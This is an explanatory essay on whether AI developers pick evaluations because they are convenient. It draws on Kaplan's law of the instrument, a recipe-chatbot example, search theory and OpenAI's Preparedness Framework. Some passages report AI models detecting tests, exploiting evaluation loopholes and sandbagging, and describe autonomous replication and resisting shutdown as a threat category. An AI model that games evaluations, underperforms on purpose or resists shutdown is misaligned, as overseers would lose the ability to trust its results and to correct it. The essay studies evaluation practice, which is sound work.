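# Do AI developers test for the risks they already know how to measure?

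## Kaplan's remark and how an AI evaluation is built

Companies that build AI systems test them before release, and often afterwards, to find out what they can do and what harm they could cause. An evaluation is any organised test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The results affect what companies do. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how a developer will manage risk as its models grow more capable. Several companies also released new models with extra safeguards that year because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

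A developer's reported risk, meaning the level of danger that it states or implies in its published documents, therefore depends partly on which evaluations it ran. In 1964 the American philosopher Abraham Kaplan wrote that researchers tend to formulate problems so that they call for methods the researchers already know how to use. If AI developers choose evaluations in the same way, they will know most about the dangers that already had a good test, and those may not be the worst ones.

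### The law of the instrument and the drunkard's search

Kaplan named the habit the law of the instrument in *The Conduct of Inquiry*, a book on method in psychology and the other behavioural sciences. "Give a small boy a hammer," he wrote on page 28, "and he will find that everything he encounters needs pounding." The blog post *Give a Small Boy a Hammer* (2011) reproduces the passage, in which psychologists are asked to help select candidates for pilot training and each turns the request into a different question. One holds long interviews. Another uses projective tests, in which the candidate interprets something ambiguous such as an inkblot, and a third runs statistics on questionnaires. A fourth says the problem is a practical one, beyond a science that cannot yet fully predict the behaviour of a rat in a maze, while a theorist works alone on a mathematical model of learning.

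The origin of the hammer saying is disputed. Quote Investigator, a website that traces quotations, found a passage about a boy with a hammer and chisel in an 1868 London periodical, but the earliest close match it found is from a speech Kaplan gave in February 1962. It found nearly the modern wording, including the nail, in a 1966 book by the psychologist Abraham Maslow. Maslow had made the underlying complaint twenty years earlier in *Problem-Centering vs. Means-Centering in Science* (1946), which lists "Fitting problems to techniques rather than vice-versa" among the mistakes of a science too absorbed in its methods.

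Kaplan restated the law in *The Library Quarterly* in October 1964, writing that we frame our problems so that the solutions seem to demand "precisely what we already happen to have at hand". This version fits a company better than it fits a lone scientist. A company's instruments are more often working software, such as a set of test questions and a program that marks the answers, than personal skills. A ready-made measure is a task set or scoring method that a developer already has working.

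In *The Conduct of Inquiry*, Kaplan also describes a drunkard who hunts for his house key under a street lamp, some distance from where he dropped it, because the light is better there. Kaplan thought that this "principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much work in the behavioural sciences. The joke was old by then. In *Joke*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2013) traces it to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, where a man who has lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue searches Copley Square. In a commentary on his book, written in December 1979 and published in July 1980, Kaplan listed the hammer and the street lamp together as "common shortcomings" he had identified.

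The law of the instrument concerns how someone frames a question, while the drunkard's search concerns where someone looks for the answer. The psychologist with the questionnaires may look carefully, but he has replaced the question of who will fly well with the question of who fills in a form in a certain way. The drunkard keeps the right question but looks in the wrong place. An AI developer can make either mistake without the other. Suppose it worries that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. If it instead asks how many medical exam questions the chatbot answers correctly, it has changed the question to suit an exam it already has. If it keeps the original question but reads only English conversations, because its staff read English, it is searching only where it is easy to look, as the drunkard does.

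Neither image shows that any particular result is wrong. Kaplan described a tendency without counting how often scientists yield to it, and a psychologist who always uses interviews may still pick good pilots. He called the law "by no means wholly pernicious" and cited the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce for the view that a person with an idea should pursue it as hard as possible and leave others to restrain it. Kaplan objected to people who push one technique and then deny that the others are science. According to Quote Investigator, the psychiatrist Kenneth Mark Colby invoked the law in 1963 to defend his own technique, the computer simulation of a neurosis, arguing that nobody could know whether the program would be of any value without trying it.

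So a critic of AI developers has to show that they chose their tests because the tests were convenient, and that a less convenient test gives a different picture of the risk. A company may instead favour a test because its product does well on it, which is self-interest and has little to do with habit. Some testimony does support Kaplan's remark. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2022 study by Zhou and colleagues in listing existing practice among the key factors that shape practitioners' choice of evaluation. It adds that those choices may not fit what decision-makers need to know. This doesn't establish the size or direction of the resulting error.

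### From a threat model to a published claim

Carro and colleagues break an evaluation into parts: the target, the task, the system under test, the inputs, whoever or whatever judges the output, the metric and the analysis. A safety evaluation usually also has a reason for worry before the test, and a decision and a public statement after it. In an invented example, a company sells a recipe chatbot for home cooks and worries about dinner guests with nut allergies.

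An AI evaluation starts with a threat model, a description of who or what could cause a harm and by which steps. For example, a cook mentions a guest's almond allergy, and the assistant later suggests a cake with marzipan, which is made largely of almonds. The cook does not notice, and the guest eats it. A ready-made measure can influence which causes the company considers, even at this stage. If the company already has a quiz about ingredients, it will first think of ignorance of ingredients. It may never write down the case in which the assistant can list marzipan's ingredients but has lost track of the allergy by the tenth message.

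The company next defines the construct, the property it wants to measure. In this case, the construct is how reliably the assistant keeps nuts out of recipes once a cook has mentioned an allergy. A neighbouring construct, knowledge of which foods contain nuts, is much easier to test. Testing that instead would be the clearest example of the law of the instrument, because it changes the question the evaluation answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) goes further than Kaplan did, arguing that benchmarks construct capability through their task definitions rather than revealing it directly, and that design choices become established practice until they look inevitable. Even if that claim is too strong, there is a danger that after a few years of ingredient quizzes, people at the company may use "allergy safety" to mean the quiz score.

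Then the company needs tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. The quiz could be a benchmark of 500 multiple-choice questions, each listing four foods, one of which contains nuts. Alternatively, the company could write 500 realistic conversations in which the allergy comes up early and the menu changes later. The quiz would be a proxy, a measure used in place of what one wants to know, and an odd one, because cooks don't ask a recipe assistant multiple-choice questions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the researcher Ofir Press similarly objects to evaluating models on tasks that humans never perform. The same paper credits SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, with avoiding this fault, because its tasks are real problems that users had reported in software projects. A program scores the SWE-bench solutions,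 so a test can be scored automatically without being artificial.

The scorer is whatever turns a system's output into a score: an answer key, a program, another AI model or a person. An answer key can mark the quiz, but recipes are harder to score. A program that searches for the letters "nut" would wrongly pass marzipan and praline and wrongly reject nutmeg and butternut squash. Carro and colleagues note that a human or AI judge becomes necessary when the criterion has no mathematical definition and nobody has labelled the right answers beforehand. An AI judge is quicker than a person, but the best automatic tools for recognising that two differently worded texts mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Carro and colleagues also advise against using a judge from the same model family, because models tend to favour their own kind of output. A company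 with no dietitian on staff therefore has a reason to go back and choose tasks that an answer key can mark. The scorer can determine the tasks, and through them the construct, even though it is nominally chosen after both.

The assistant gets 480 of the 500 questions right, or 96 per cent. This sort of average usually comes with the benchmark, and it hides whether the 20 errors are scattered or all fall on desserts. Carro and colleagues warn that evaluators who confuse a criterion with its metric, the formula that puts a number on it, can no longer ask whether the metric was appropriate. If the 500 questions are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy on the whole pool runs from about 94.3 to 97.7 per cent. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has published a method for estimating what it calls generalized accuracy, with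 results for 22 leading models on three popular benchmarks. The trade outlet Executive Gov reports that NIST also cautions that its two measures of accuracy can differ and need separate calculations. None of these calculations can extend a result from quiz questions to conversations, because conversations belong to a different pool.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. In developers' safety policies, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. The recipe company instead sets a minimum score, and won't release a version that scores below 95 per cent. The confidence interval includes that figure, so a different 500 questions might have reversed the decision. The threshold ought to come from the threat model. With 10,000 allergy conversations a week, a 4 per cent failure rate would mean 400 dangerous recipes, provided that the quiz's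 error rate carried over to conversations, which nobody has checked. The previous version's quiz score, 94, is a more convenient basis for the threshold.

The last step is the published claim. The company can truthfully say that the assistant answered 96 per cent of 500 multiple-choice questions about ingredients correctly. Saying that the assistant is safe for people with nut allergies would go far beyond that evidence. How far depends on the quiz's construct validity, the degree to which its score reflects the construct. The company could investigate this by asking a dietitian to judge a few hundred conversations and comparing versions of the assistant on both measures, but nothing requires it to. Early in 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance and described consistent practices for the validity, transparency and reproducibility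 of evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### Capability tests, safety benchmarks and red-teaming

The ingredient quiz is a capability test, which measures what the system can do. A safety benchmark measures how the system tends to behave across a fixed set of situations, for instance by counting how many of 500 scripted allergy conversations end in a dangerous recipe. In red-teaming, people or programs look for weaknesses by trying to make the system behave harmfully. A red team might bury the allergy in a long message, insist that it is mild, or switch to Portuguese halfway through.

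These methods support different conclusions. An assistant can score highly on the capability test and still fail the safety benchmark, because it may not apply what it knows. A high capability score is reassuring in a harmless subject, but in a dangerous one, such as pathogens, it is a reason for more caution. Carro and colleagues describe red-teaming as largely trial and error. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter it. If the red team finds nothing, the system may be robust, or the attackers may have lacked time or imagination.

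Official guidance draws similar lines. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that work on AI testing, excludes red-team testing, evaluations of AI agents (which use tools and carry out long tasks), and advice on how to build one's own evaluation. A division of labour explains these exclusions at least as well as Kaplan's hammer does, since NAAIMES refers readers to other guidance for agents, where the design of the surrounding software and of the closed test environment raises problems of its own. Red-teaming also overlaps with benchmarking. NAAIMES mentions that evaluators can automate some red-teaming, such as tests of whether a model refuses a request. Once a red team saves its successful attacks and replays them against each new version, it has a benchmark, but the benchmark covers only the attacks somebody has already thought of.

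### Speed, repetition and cost

Developers have good reasons to want automatic tests. They seldom evaluate a single finished assistant, because training and later adjustment produce a series of versions, any of which may have lost a good behavior the previous one had. If a dietitian needs five minutes to judge one conversation, 500 conversations take about 42 hours, and twenty versions take about 21 working weeks. A program with an answer key marks them all in minutes. Automatic tests are also repeatable. If a different dietitian judges each version, the company cannot easily tell whether a different result comes from the assistant or the judge. Outsiders who want to check a result also need consistent marking.

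Developers would need some proxies even with an unlimited budget. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that nobody can test a system on every possible input or in every condition of use, so every benchmark is a sample standing in for something larger. Automatic evaluation can also be expensive. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. A ready-made measure does reliably save developers the labour of designing new tasks and a new scorer.

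Reusing benchmarks also creates problems. *Benchmarking is Broken* notes that many popular benchmarks are years old, which makes it more likely that their questions have ended up in the training data, where a model can memorise them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The lack of a benchmark may matter as much as the flaws in old ones. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* suggests that AI systems may remain unable to keep learning over long periods partly because the field lacks a strong benchmark for that ability. This is a conjecture about an ability, and nobody has shown that dangers are neglected for the same reason, but the mechanism would be the one Kaplan described.

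*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* cites the engineer Hamel Husain, who has seen teams overwhelmed by "prefab" metrics skip the most vital step, looking at the data. For the recipe company, that might mean spending an afternoon reading fifty real conversations in which a cook mentions an allergy. If the assistant forgets the allergy in one conversation out of 25, the chance that at least one of the fifty shows it is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent. Even a thousand runs of the quiz could miss the problem, because no quiz question lasts ten messages. Whether the reading is worth the time depends on how much harm a missed danger would do and how much the quiz already reveals about it.

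## When choosing convenient tests distorts a risk estimate

A company that picks its tests for convenience can misjudge its risk in two ways. It may have no test for some danger and leave that danger out of its total risk estimate. This is an error of coverage, the share of relevant risks that a set of evaluations tests. Or it may test a danger with a proxy that measures it inaccurately. The first error lowers the estimate and the second can raise it, so the estimate may end up too low or too high.

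### Coverage errors and proxy errors

Suppose we knew that the recipe assistant would harm 100 people in a year, each in only one way. It would make 10 people ill by getting an ingredient wrong and 20 by recommending unsafe cooking temperatures. It would harm 30 by forgetting an allergy partway through a conversation and 40 by encouraging unhealthy diets over several months.

The company has working tests only for ingredients and temperatures. The ingredient quiz is harder than the questions cooks ask, so the company expects 15 cases when only 10 will occur. The program that checks temperatures misses instructions such as "fry until golden", so the company expects 10 cases when 20 will occur.

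| Harm | True cases | Estimate with gaps at 0 | Estimate with gaps at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ingredient | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Unsafe temperature | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Forgotten allergy | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Unhealthy diet | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 85 |

If the company counts untested harms as zero, it reports 25 cases and misses 75. Errors in its two tests account for only 5 of the missed cases, because the quiz overstates one harm by 5 and the temperature program understates another by 10. The other 70 come from the harms it didn't test. Perfecting both tests would raise the reported risk only to 30, whereas adding a rough guess of 30 cases for each untested harm would raise it to 85.

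More generally, the error in the total is the sum of reading minus true harm for every tested risk and assigned value minus true harm for every untested one. This error can be positive or negative. If the company entered 50 for each untested risk, it would report 125. If its two tests gave readings of 60 and 55, it would report 115 even if it entered zero for both untested risks. To tell whether a developer understates its risk, we need to know which way its proxies err and what values it assigns to untested risks.

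The company might also extrapolate from its two readings, which average 12.5, to a total of 50 for all four harms. This would be reasonable if it had picked the tested harms at random, but it picked them because tests existed. In this example, the harms with tests happen to be smaller, with a true average of 15 against 35 for the others. If the company had instead had accurate tests for allergies and diets, the same method would have given 140.

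So it matters whether easily tested risks tend to be smaller than other risks, and we can't infer that from Kaplan's law. Once developers can measure a danger, they can train a system to avoid it, which would make the measured dangers smaller. But people often build tests for things that have already hurt somebody, so the measured dangers would tend to be larger for that reason.

Research on human genes offers some evidence of how scientists divide their attention between what is easy to study and what is important. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, predicted the number of papers on each gene from 15 of its physical, chemical and biological features, such as its length and how much of its protein a common laboratory cell line contains. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the actual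 numbers, and earlier researchers had suspected that all 15 features affect how easily a gene can be studied with traditional methods. Scientists also gave some weight to importance, since the most studied genes were three to five times as likely as others to show signs of medical relevance. But the most studied genes received about thirteen times as much attention as the least studied. The 16 per cent of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 also still accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015.

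A later analysis, *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, also found that neglected genes tend to be harder to study with standard methods. If AI evaluation works like gene research, developers will choose which risks to test for based partly on how dangerous they are, but more on how easy they are to test for.

### What to enter for an untested risk

Chemical regulators have faced this problem for decades because most chemicals on the market lack the data needed to identify their harms. *Advancing the science on chemical classes*, citing a 2009 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, describes a tendency to assume that such chemicals pose no risk. It also describes "regrettable substitution", in which a manufacturer replaces a hazardous chemical with a similar but less tested one that may be just as harmful. People comparing AI systems could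 likewise assume that a less tested system is safer. A rival with an identical recipe assistant could run only the temperature program, report 10 cases against its competitor's 25, and look safer.

The Toxicological Priority Index combines many laboratory tests into one score for ranking chemicals, and it counts any missing test as zero. In *Characterizing the effects of missing data and evaluating imputation methods*, To, Fry and Reif (2018) examined 426 chemicals and 1,092 tests, with up to 94 per cent of the results missing for a single chemical. They warn that such gaps make less-studied chemicals rank artificially low. When they simulated seven ways of filling the gaps, using the highest value seen on each test raised the scores a great deal but changed the ranking less than using the lowest. The method of filling gaps can therefore change how dangerous all the chemicals look while leaving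 their order nearly intact.

A regulator can instead enter a default value. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (2026), from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), says that its defaults represent typical conditions and are not necessarily cautious. The guess of 30 in the recipe example is such a default, and it is still below the untested harms' true average of 35. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* argues that defaults based on a reasonable worst case would give companies an incentive to produce better data. A committee of the US National Academies also listed incentives for research among the aims to consider when choosing defaults.

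If the recipe company counts each untested risk as zero, an accurate new test for unhealthy diets would raise its reported risk from 25 to 65. If it counts each one as 50, the same test would lower its reported risk from 125 to 115. A company that cares how its numbers look therefore has a reason to build the test only if it assigns untested risks a cautious default value.

A developer that lacks data on a risk could also leave it out of the estimate and report the gap. Rudén and Hansson recommended this for European chemicals law in *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step* (2009), asking regulators to report missing data systematically and take it into account when managing risk. They also pointed out that the testing required for a substance under the law depends mainly on how many tonnes of it a company makes or imports. Tonnage is easy to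 measure, but a highly toxic substance made in small amounts may do more damage than a mild one made in bulk.

Some AI developers follow a stricter rule and act as though a system has a dangerous ability unless testing can rule it out. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it put stronger safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4. Weak tests rule out less, so under this rule poor testing raises the reported risk. But the rule only works for dangers that somebody has listed. If the recipe company never listed unhealthy diets as a danger, nobody will ask whether its tests have ruled them out.

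### Why looking under the lamp can be the right start

Convenient tests have a good defence in search theory, the mathematics of looking for things efficiently. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, considers a target hidden in one of several boxes. Some boxes take longer to search than others, and the searcher may overlook the target even in the right box. To find it as soon as possible on average, the searcher should always choose the box with the highest value of

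probability that the target is there × chance of detecting it if it is there ÷ time needed.

Blackwell and Black independently proved this in the 1960s. In his proof, Black plotted the chance of having found the target against the time spent. Each look adds a segment whose slope is the probability of success on that look divided by the time it takes. Taking the steepest segments first minimises the area that represents the expected search time. This order is always possible because each failed look in a box makes the next look there less promising.

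Say the recipe company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its assistant has no serious hazard. It gives 15 per cent to a hazard in the light, where it has a good test, and 35 per cent to a hazard in the dark, where it has a poor one. The good test takes one week and would catch a hazard 90 per cent of the time. The poor test takes two weeks and would catch one 20 per cent of the time. The ratio is 0.15 × 0.9 ÷ 1 = 0.135 for the light and 0.35 × 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.035 for the dark. The company should look in the light first, even though a hazard is more than twice as likely to be in the dark. (Lidbetter's boxes always contain a target, but allowing for the possibility that there is none scales both ratios equally, so the order stays the same.)

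The test in the light finds nothing. The probability of that result was 1 − 0.135 = 0.865. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a hazard in the light is now 0.015 ÷ 0.865, or about 2 per cent, and the chance of one in the dark is 0.35 ÷ 0.865, or about 40 per cent. The chance of a hazard in either place has fallen only from 50 per cent to about 42 per cent. The ratios are now about 0.016 for the light and 0.040 for the dark, so the company should switch to testing in the dark.

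If the company then uses the poor test five times over ten weeks and again finds nothing, the probability of a hazard falls to about 21 per cent, assuming each use has an independent chance of finding one. If it instead spends the ten weeks repeating the good test, the probability can never drop below 0.35 ÷ 0.85, or about 41 per cent. The company was right to start with the convenient test, but it would be wrong to stop there and conclude from the empty result that it is safe. It may have good reasons to stop, such as the cost of delay, but it should then act on the remaining 42 per cent chance of a serious hazard.

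*DeepSight* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing language models, reports results for 14 models on nine dimensions of severe risk. The models' average safety scores were 96.7 and 95.0 per cent on two of these dimensions, labelled AIRD and EvalFaking. *DeepSight* describes both as nearly saturated, meaning that leading systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them, and infers that current techniques effectively address the risks. That may be true, but an easy test would produce the same scores. *DeepSight* does warn that models near the top of its overall ranking may still have critical weaknesses on particular dimensions.

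How much an empty search proves depends on how likely it was to find the object if the object was there, and searchers rarely know that. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders for 31 days and heard nothing. The French investigators then searched a new area that suited their sonar, which is fairly close to what Kaplan's drunkard does. They found nothing there, nor in a third underwater search in 2010.

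The investigators then asked Stone and colleagues to work out where the wreck was most likely to be, given all the failed searches. The team estimated a 77 per cent chance that a ship passing within 1,730 metres would hear at least one beacon. This estimate allowed for damage, since they thought that each beacon had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the crash and that the two would probably survive or fail together. Because they doubted the beacons, they also drew a second map that assumed both had failed. In April 2011, after a week of searching, a new expedition found the wreck in an area that the listening ships had thoroughly covered, so both beacons had apparently failed.

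Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, notes that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had believed the area already searched was empty. Welsh also warns that a Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties the analyst chooses to include. More passes by the same ships would not have helped, because every pass relied on the same dead beacons. Similarly, a program that looks for the letters "nut" will miss marzipan however many recipes it checks. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) models the same problem in research, where adding studies averages out random error but does not remove a blind spot that comes from their shared methods.

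The problem is worse if someone is hiding the target. In Lidbetter's game, if the searcher never opens a certain box, the hider can put the target there and the search never ends. One natural strategy for the hider is to choose each box with probability proportional to its search time divided by its detection chance. With the recipe company's figures, that would put the hazard in the dark nine times out of ten. This strategy isn't always the best one, but an optimal hider always gives every box some chance. Accidents have no hider, but a person who wants to misuse an AI system and knows which tests its developer runs is in much the same position as one.

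### Why rational people stay under the lamp

A searcher who follows Lidbetter's rule stops looking under the lamp after finding nothing there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) offers one explanation of why people might reasonably stay. In its model, a group of agents choose among projects of unknown value in two rounds, and everyone sees the first-round results before choosing again.

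Suppose there are five projects and at least five agents. Each project has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 0, a 30 per cent chance of being worth 4 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth 10. If nobody knows anything in advance, the agents try all five projects between them in the first round, then move to the best one in the second. Each earns about 8.3 on average over both rounds.

Now suppose everybody learns at the start that one particular project is worth 4. An agent who tries a different one can expect 2.2 in the first round, which is 1.8 less than the known project pays. The agent also gets a 10 per cent chance of earning 6 more in the second round, but this adds only 0.6 to the expected payoff. So everybody takes the known project twice and earns 8, less than they would have earned without that information. Exploring would have helped the whole group, but only the explorer would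 have had to accept a lower expected payoff in the first round.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment. Revealing a medium-value project cut the group's earnings by 5 per cent and its chance of finding the best outcome by 56 per cent, compared with revealing nothing. They also examined research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely where scientists had found moderately promising genes before 2000 than where all the early leads had been poor. Competition weakened the effect in both settings.

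A mediocre benchmark that everybody accepts could play the same role as the project worth 4. A developer that builds a better test pays for it alone, but its rivals can use it too. The incentive to build one may be even weaker than in the model. A scientist gains from finding an important gene, whereas a developer that finds a serious hazard in its own product may have to delay a release.

### Medawar's art of the soluble

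The biologist Peter Medawar made a broader case for tractable problems in a 1964 review of Arthur Koestler's *The Act of Creation*, where he answered the complaint that scientists avoid the big questions. Taylor (1991), in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*, quotes him: "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." Medawar thought that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence, and that a scientist's job is to solve problems, not merely grapple with them. He accepted that some of the most important problems in biology were therefore not yet on the agenda of practical research.

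If an AI system can help a novice make a weapon, that matters however hard it is to measure. The evolutionary biologist George C. Williams wrote in Edge's *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* (1998) that "for a problem to be scientifically important it has to be soluble," but this is the wrong rule for assessing risk.

Medawar's version is harder to dismiss because it still requires the problem to be important. Farnam Street quotes his later warning to young scientists that "dull or piffling problems yield dull or piffling answers". Scientists may well forget that half of his advice. *Ten Simple Rules for Doing Your Best Research, According to Hamming* reports the mathematician Richard Hamming's view that the average scientist spends almost all his time on problems he himself believes are unimportant.

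Even so, the argument doesn't fully apply to a company with a product to release. When a biologist puts off a hard problem, everybody can see that it is still open. The recipe company can't release its assistant and also put off the question of whether it harms people. The possible harms determine what the company has to answer, and releasing the assistant amounts to an answer about all of them, including those it hasn't tested.

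Medawar is right that there is no point in running a hopeless test. If the poor test in the search example had no chance of catching a hazard, its ratio would be zero and the company should never use it. But the company could build a better one. If it raised the chance of detection in the dark from 20 to 60 per cent, one two-week search that found nothing would lower the probability of a hazard from 42 per cent to about 24. The original test needed five searches over ten weeks to do slightly better. The company could also reduce a harm it cannot measure, for instance by making the assistant repeat the guest's allergies before every recipe.

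### Goodhart's law, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance

Before any system takes the test, the company has already made the mistake that Kaplan described. Other problems that can spoil a score later are easy to confuse with this mistake. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, gives Goodhart's law in its usual form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, after whom the law is named.

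Goodhart's law would apply if the recipe company adjusted its assistant until the quiz score rose from 96 to 99 per cent, while the assistant still forgot allergies as often as before. Trying to raise the score would have weakened whatever connection the quiz had with safe cooking. But the quiz was already a poor guide to long conversations before anyone tried to raise the score.

Leaked answers are a different problem. The company can check whether the assistant memorised the quiz from its training data by writing 500 new questions of the same kind and seeing if the score drops. The new questions still wouldn't measure whether the assistant forgets allergies. Memorised answers make a system look safer on a safety benchmark but more dangerous on a test of dangerous knowledge.

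Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse in an evaluation than it does elsewhere, which makes a dangerous ability look weaker than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments. A company could still choose the wrong tests even if its model never sandbagged.

These problems can make each other worse. When a company reuses a convenient test for years, its developers have more time to tune for it and the answers have more time to leak. A misleading benchmark score alone is therefore poor evidence that somebody chose the benchmark for convenience.

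### Five predictions

If developers choose tests for convenience, and the choice distorts the risk they report, five things should follow. Each could also have another explanation.

1. **Developers' policies will favour measurable risks.** They will set capability thresholds for dangers that have tests, and treat other dangers vaguely or leave them out. There can be a sound reason for this, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a system has crossed it. It would be more telling if a developer called a danger serious and then dropped it for want of a test.

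2. **Coverage will follow ease of scoring.** *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) warns of one case. If evaluators connect to a model through its programming interface and score only its accuracy, they will not learn how consistently the finished product answers, which sources it draws on or whether its safety mechanisms hold. A thorough check would resemble Stoeger and colleagues' study of genes, and ask whether ease or severity better predicts how much testing a risk gets.

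3. **Scores will move with the scorer.** If an answer key, an AI judge and a person give the same outputs very different safety scores, at least one of them is misreading the construct. This would establish a proxy error. It would support Kaplan's point only if developers also tend to use the cheaper scorer without checking it.

4. **Costlier measurement will give different answers.** *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that current safety evaluations rarely measure harmful uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Measuring it takes experiments with human subjects. The theory doesn't predict whether such trials will find more risk or less. If they mostly agree with the quick tests, convenience does little damage.

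5. **Harms will surface where nobody measured.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions error-prone models whose benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable ones, so that the difference showed only in use. This is the weakest of the five predictions. Developers fix many of the problems they find, so the remaining harms would cluster in untested places even if they had chosen their tests perfectly. An incident counts for more if somebody had named the danger beforehand and a test was feasible.

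## What developers' own risk policies say about measurability

In published policies, several AI developers explain which dangers they test for most closely and why. If convenience guides their choices, these policies should favour dangers the companies can already measure. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lists measurability among its conditions for close attention, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives ease of assessment as a reason for one of its choices. But both companies also give reasons related to the danger itself.

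### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI watches some of these capabilities, its "Tracked Categories", more closely than the rest. It tests for them before every major release, and if a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. A capability belongs in this group if the risk it creates is:

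1. plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from advanced AI to severe harm;
2. measurable, meaning that OpenAI can "construct or adopt" evaluations of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm;
3. severe, meaning that a plausible threat model ends in severe harm as defined above;
4. net new, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021 or so;
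5. instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

OpenAI decided that three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (the ability of AI to speed up AI research). It acknowledges that a similar policy from Meta partly informed the criteria.

The words "construct or adopt" mean that this criterion would admit a danger with no test at all, provided that OpenAI could build one. This differs from the habit Abraham Kaplan complained about, in which researchers favour the methods they already have. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the policy, describes the tracked areas more narrowly, as the ones "where we have mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". A company that applied the first description would look for dangers and then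 build tests for them, whereas one that applied the second would wait until the tests existed.

OpenAI required risks to be measurable, but the three areas don't fit that description very well, because no single test could settle whether a model has reached their thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A test with an answer key can't measure that. The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons requires "meaningful" help to novices, and the outside critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that this could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them.

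OpenAI also uses biological tests as a proxy for chemical ones when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in that area. Its stated reason is that biological weapons could do more damage.

### Nuclear weapons, self-copying models and persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked group to a new one, "Research Categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these capabilities, but sets no thresholds.

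OpenAI gave two reasons for moving nuclear weapons to a different category in its risk policy. The first is that building a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply. The second is that governments keep much of the necessary expertise secret, so nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". The need for fissile material is a reason to think the risk is smaller, whereas the secrecy mainly makes the risk hard for OpenAI to measure. Secrecy may also keep dangerous information out of a model's training data, but OpenAI can't be sure of that without a proper test.

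OpenAI's treatment of nuclear risks is the closest it comes to calling a danger serious and then setting it aside because it lacks a test. It judged these risks likely to be substantially more severe, apparently than radiological ones, and said it would therefore prioritize research on them. It also planned to consult US national security officials. The barrier is legal rather than a matter of habit, since a private company cannot gain access to weapons secrets by being open-minded.

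OpenAI tests whether its models refuse dangerous questions about building weapons. Such a test is much easier to run, because a scorer needs no secret knowledge to see that a model declined to answer. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how much the model could tell somebody who found a way around the refusals.

Autonomous replication is the ability of a model to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI used to include it in a broader category, Model Autonomy. In 2025 it kept self-improvement, another part of that category, as a tracked category and made autonomous replication a research category, because its threat models for replication were not yet mature enough. Nobody knows which abilities to test until someone has described how a self-copying model would cause harm. The threat models may have stayed immature because OpenAI had no test to prompt the work,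 but nothing in its explanation suggests this.

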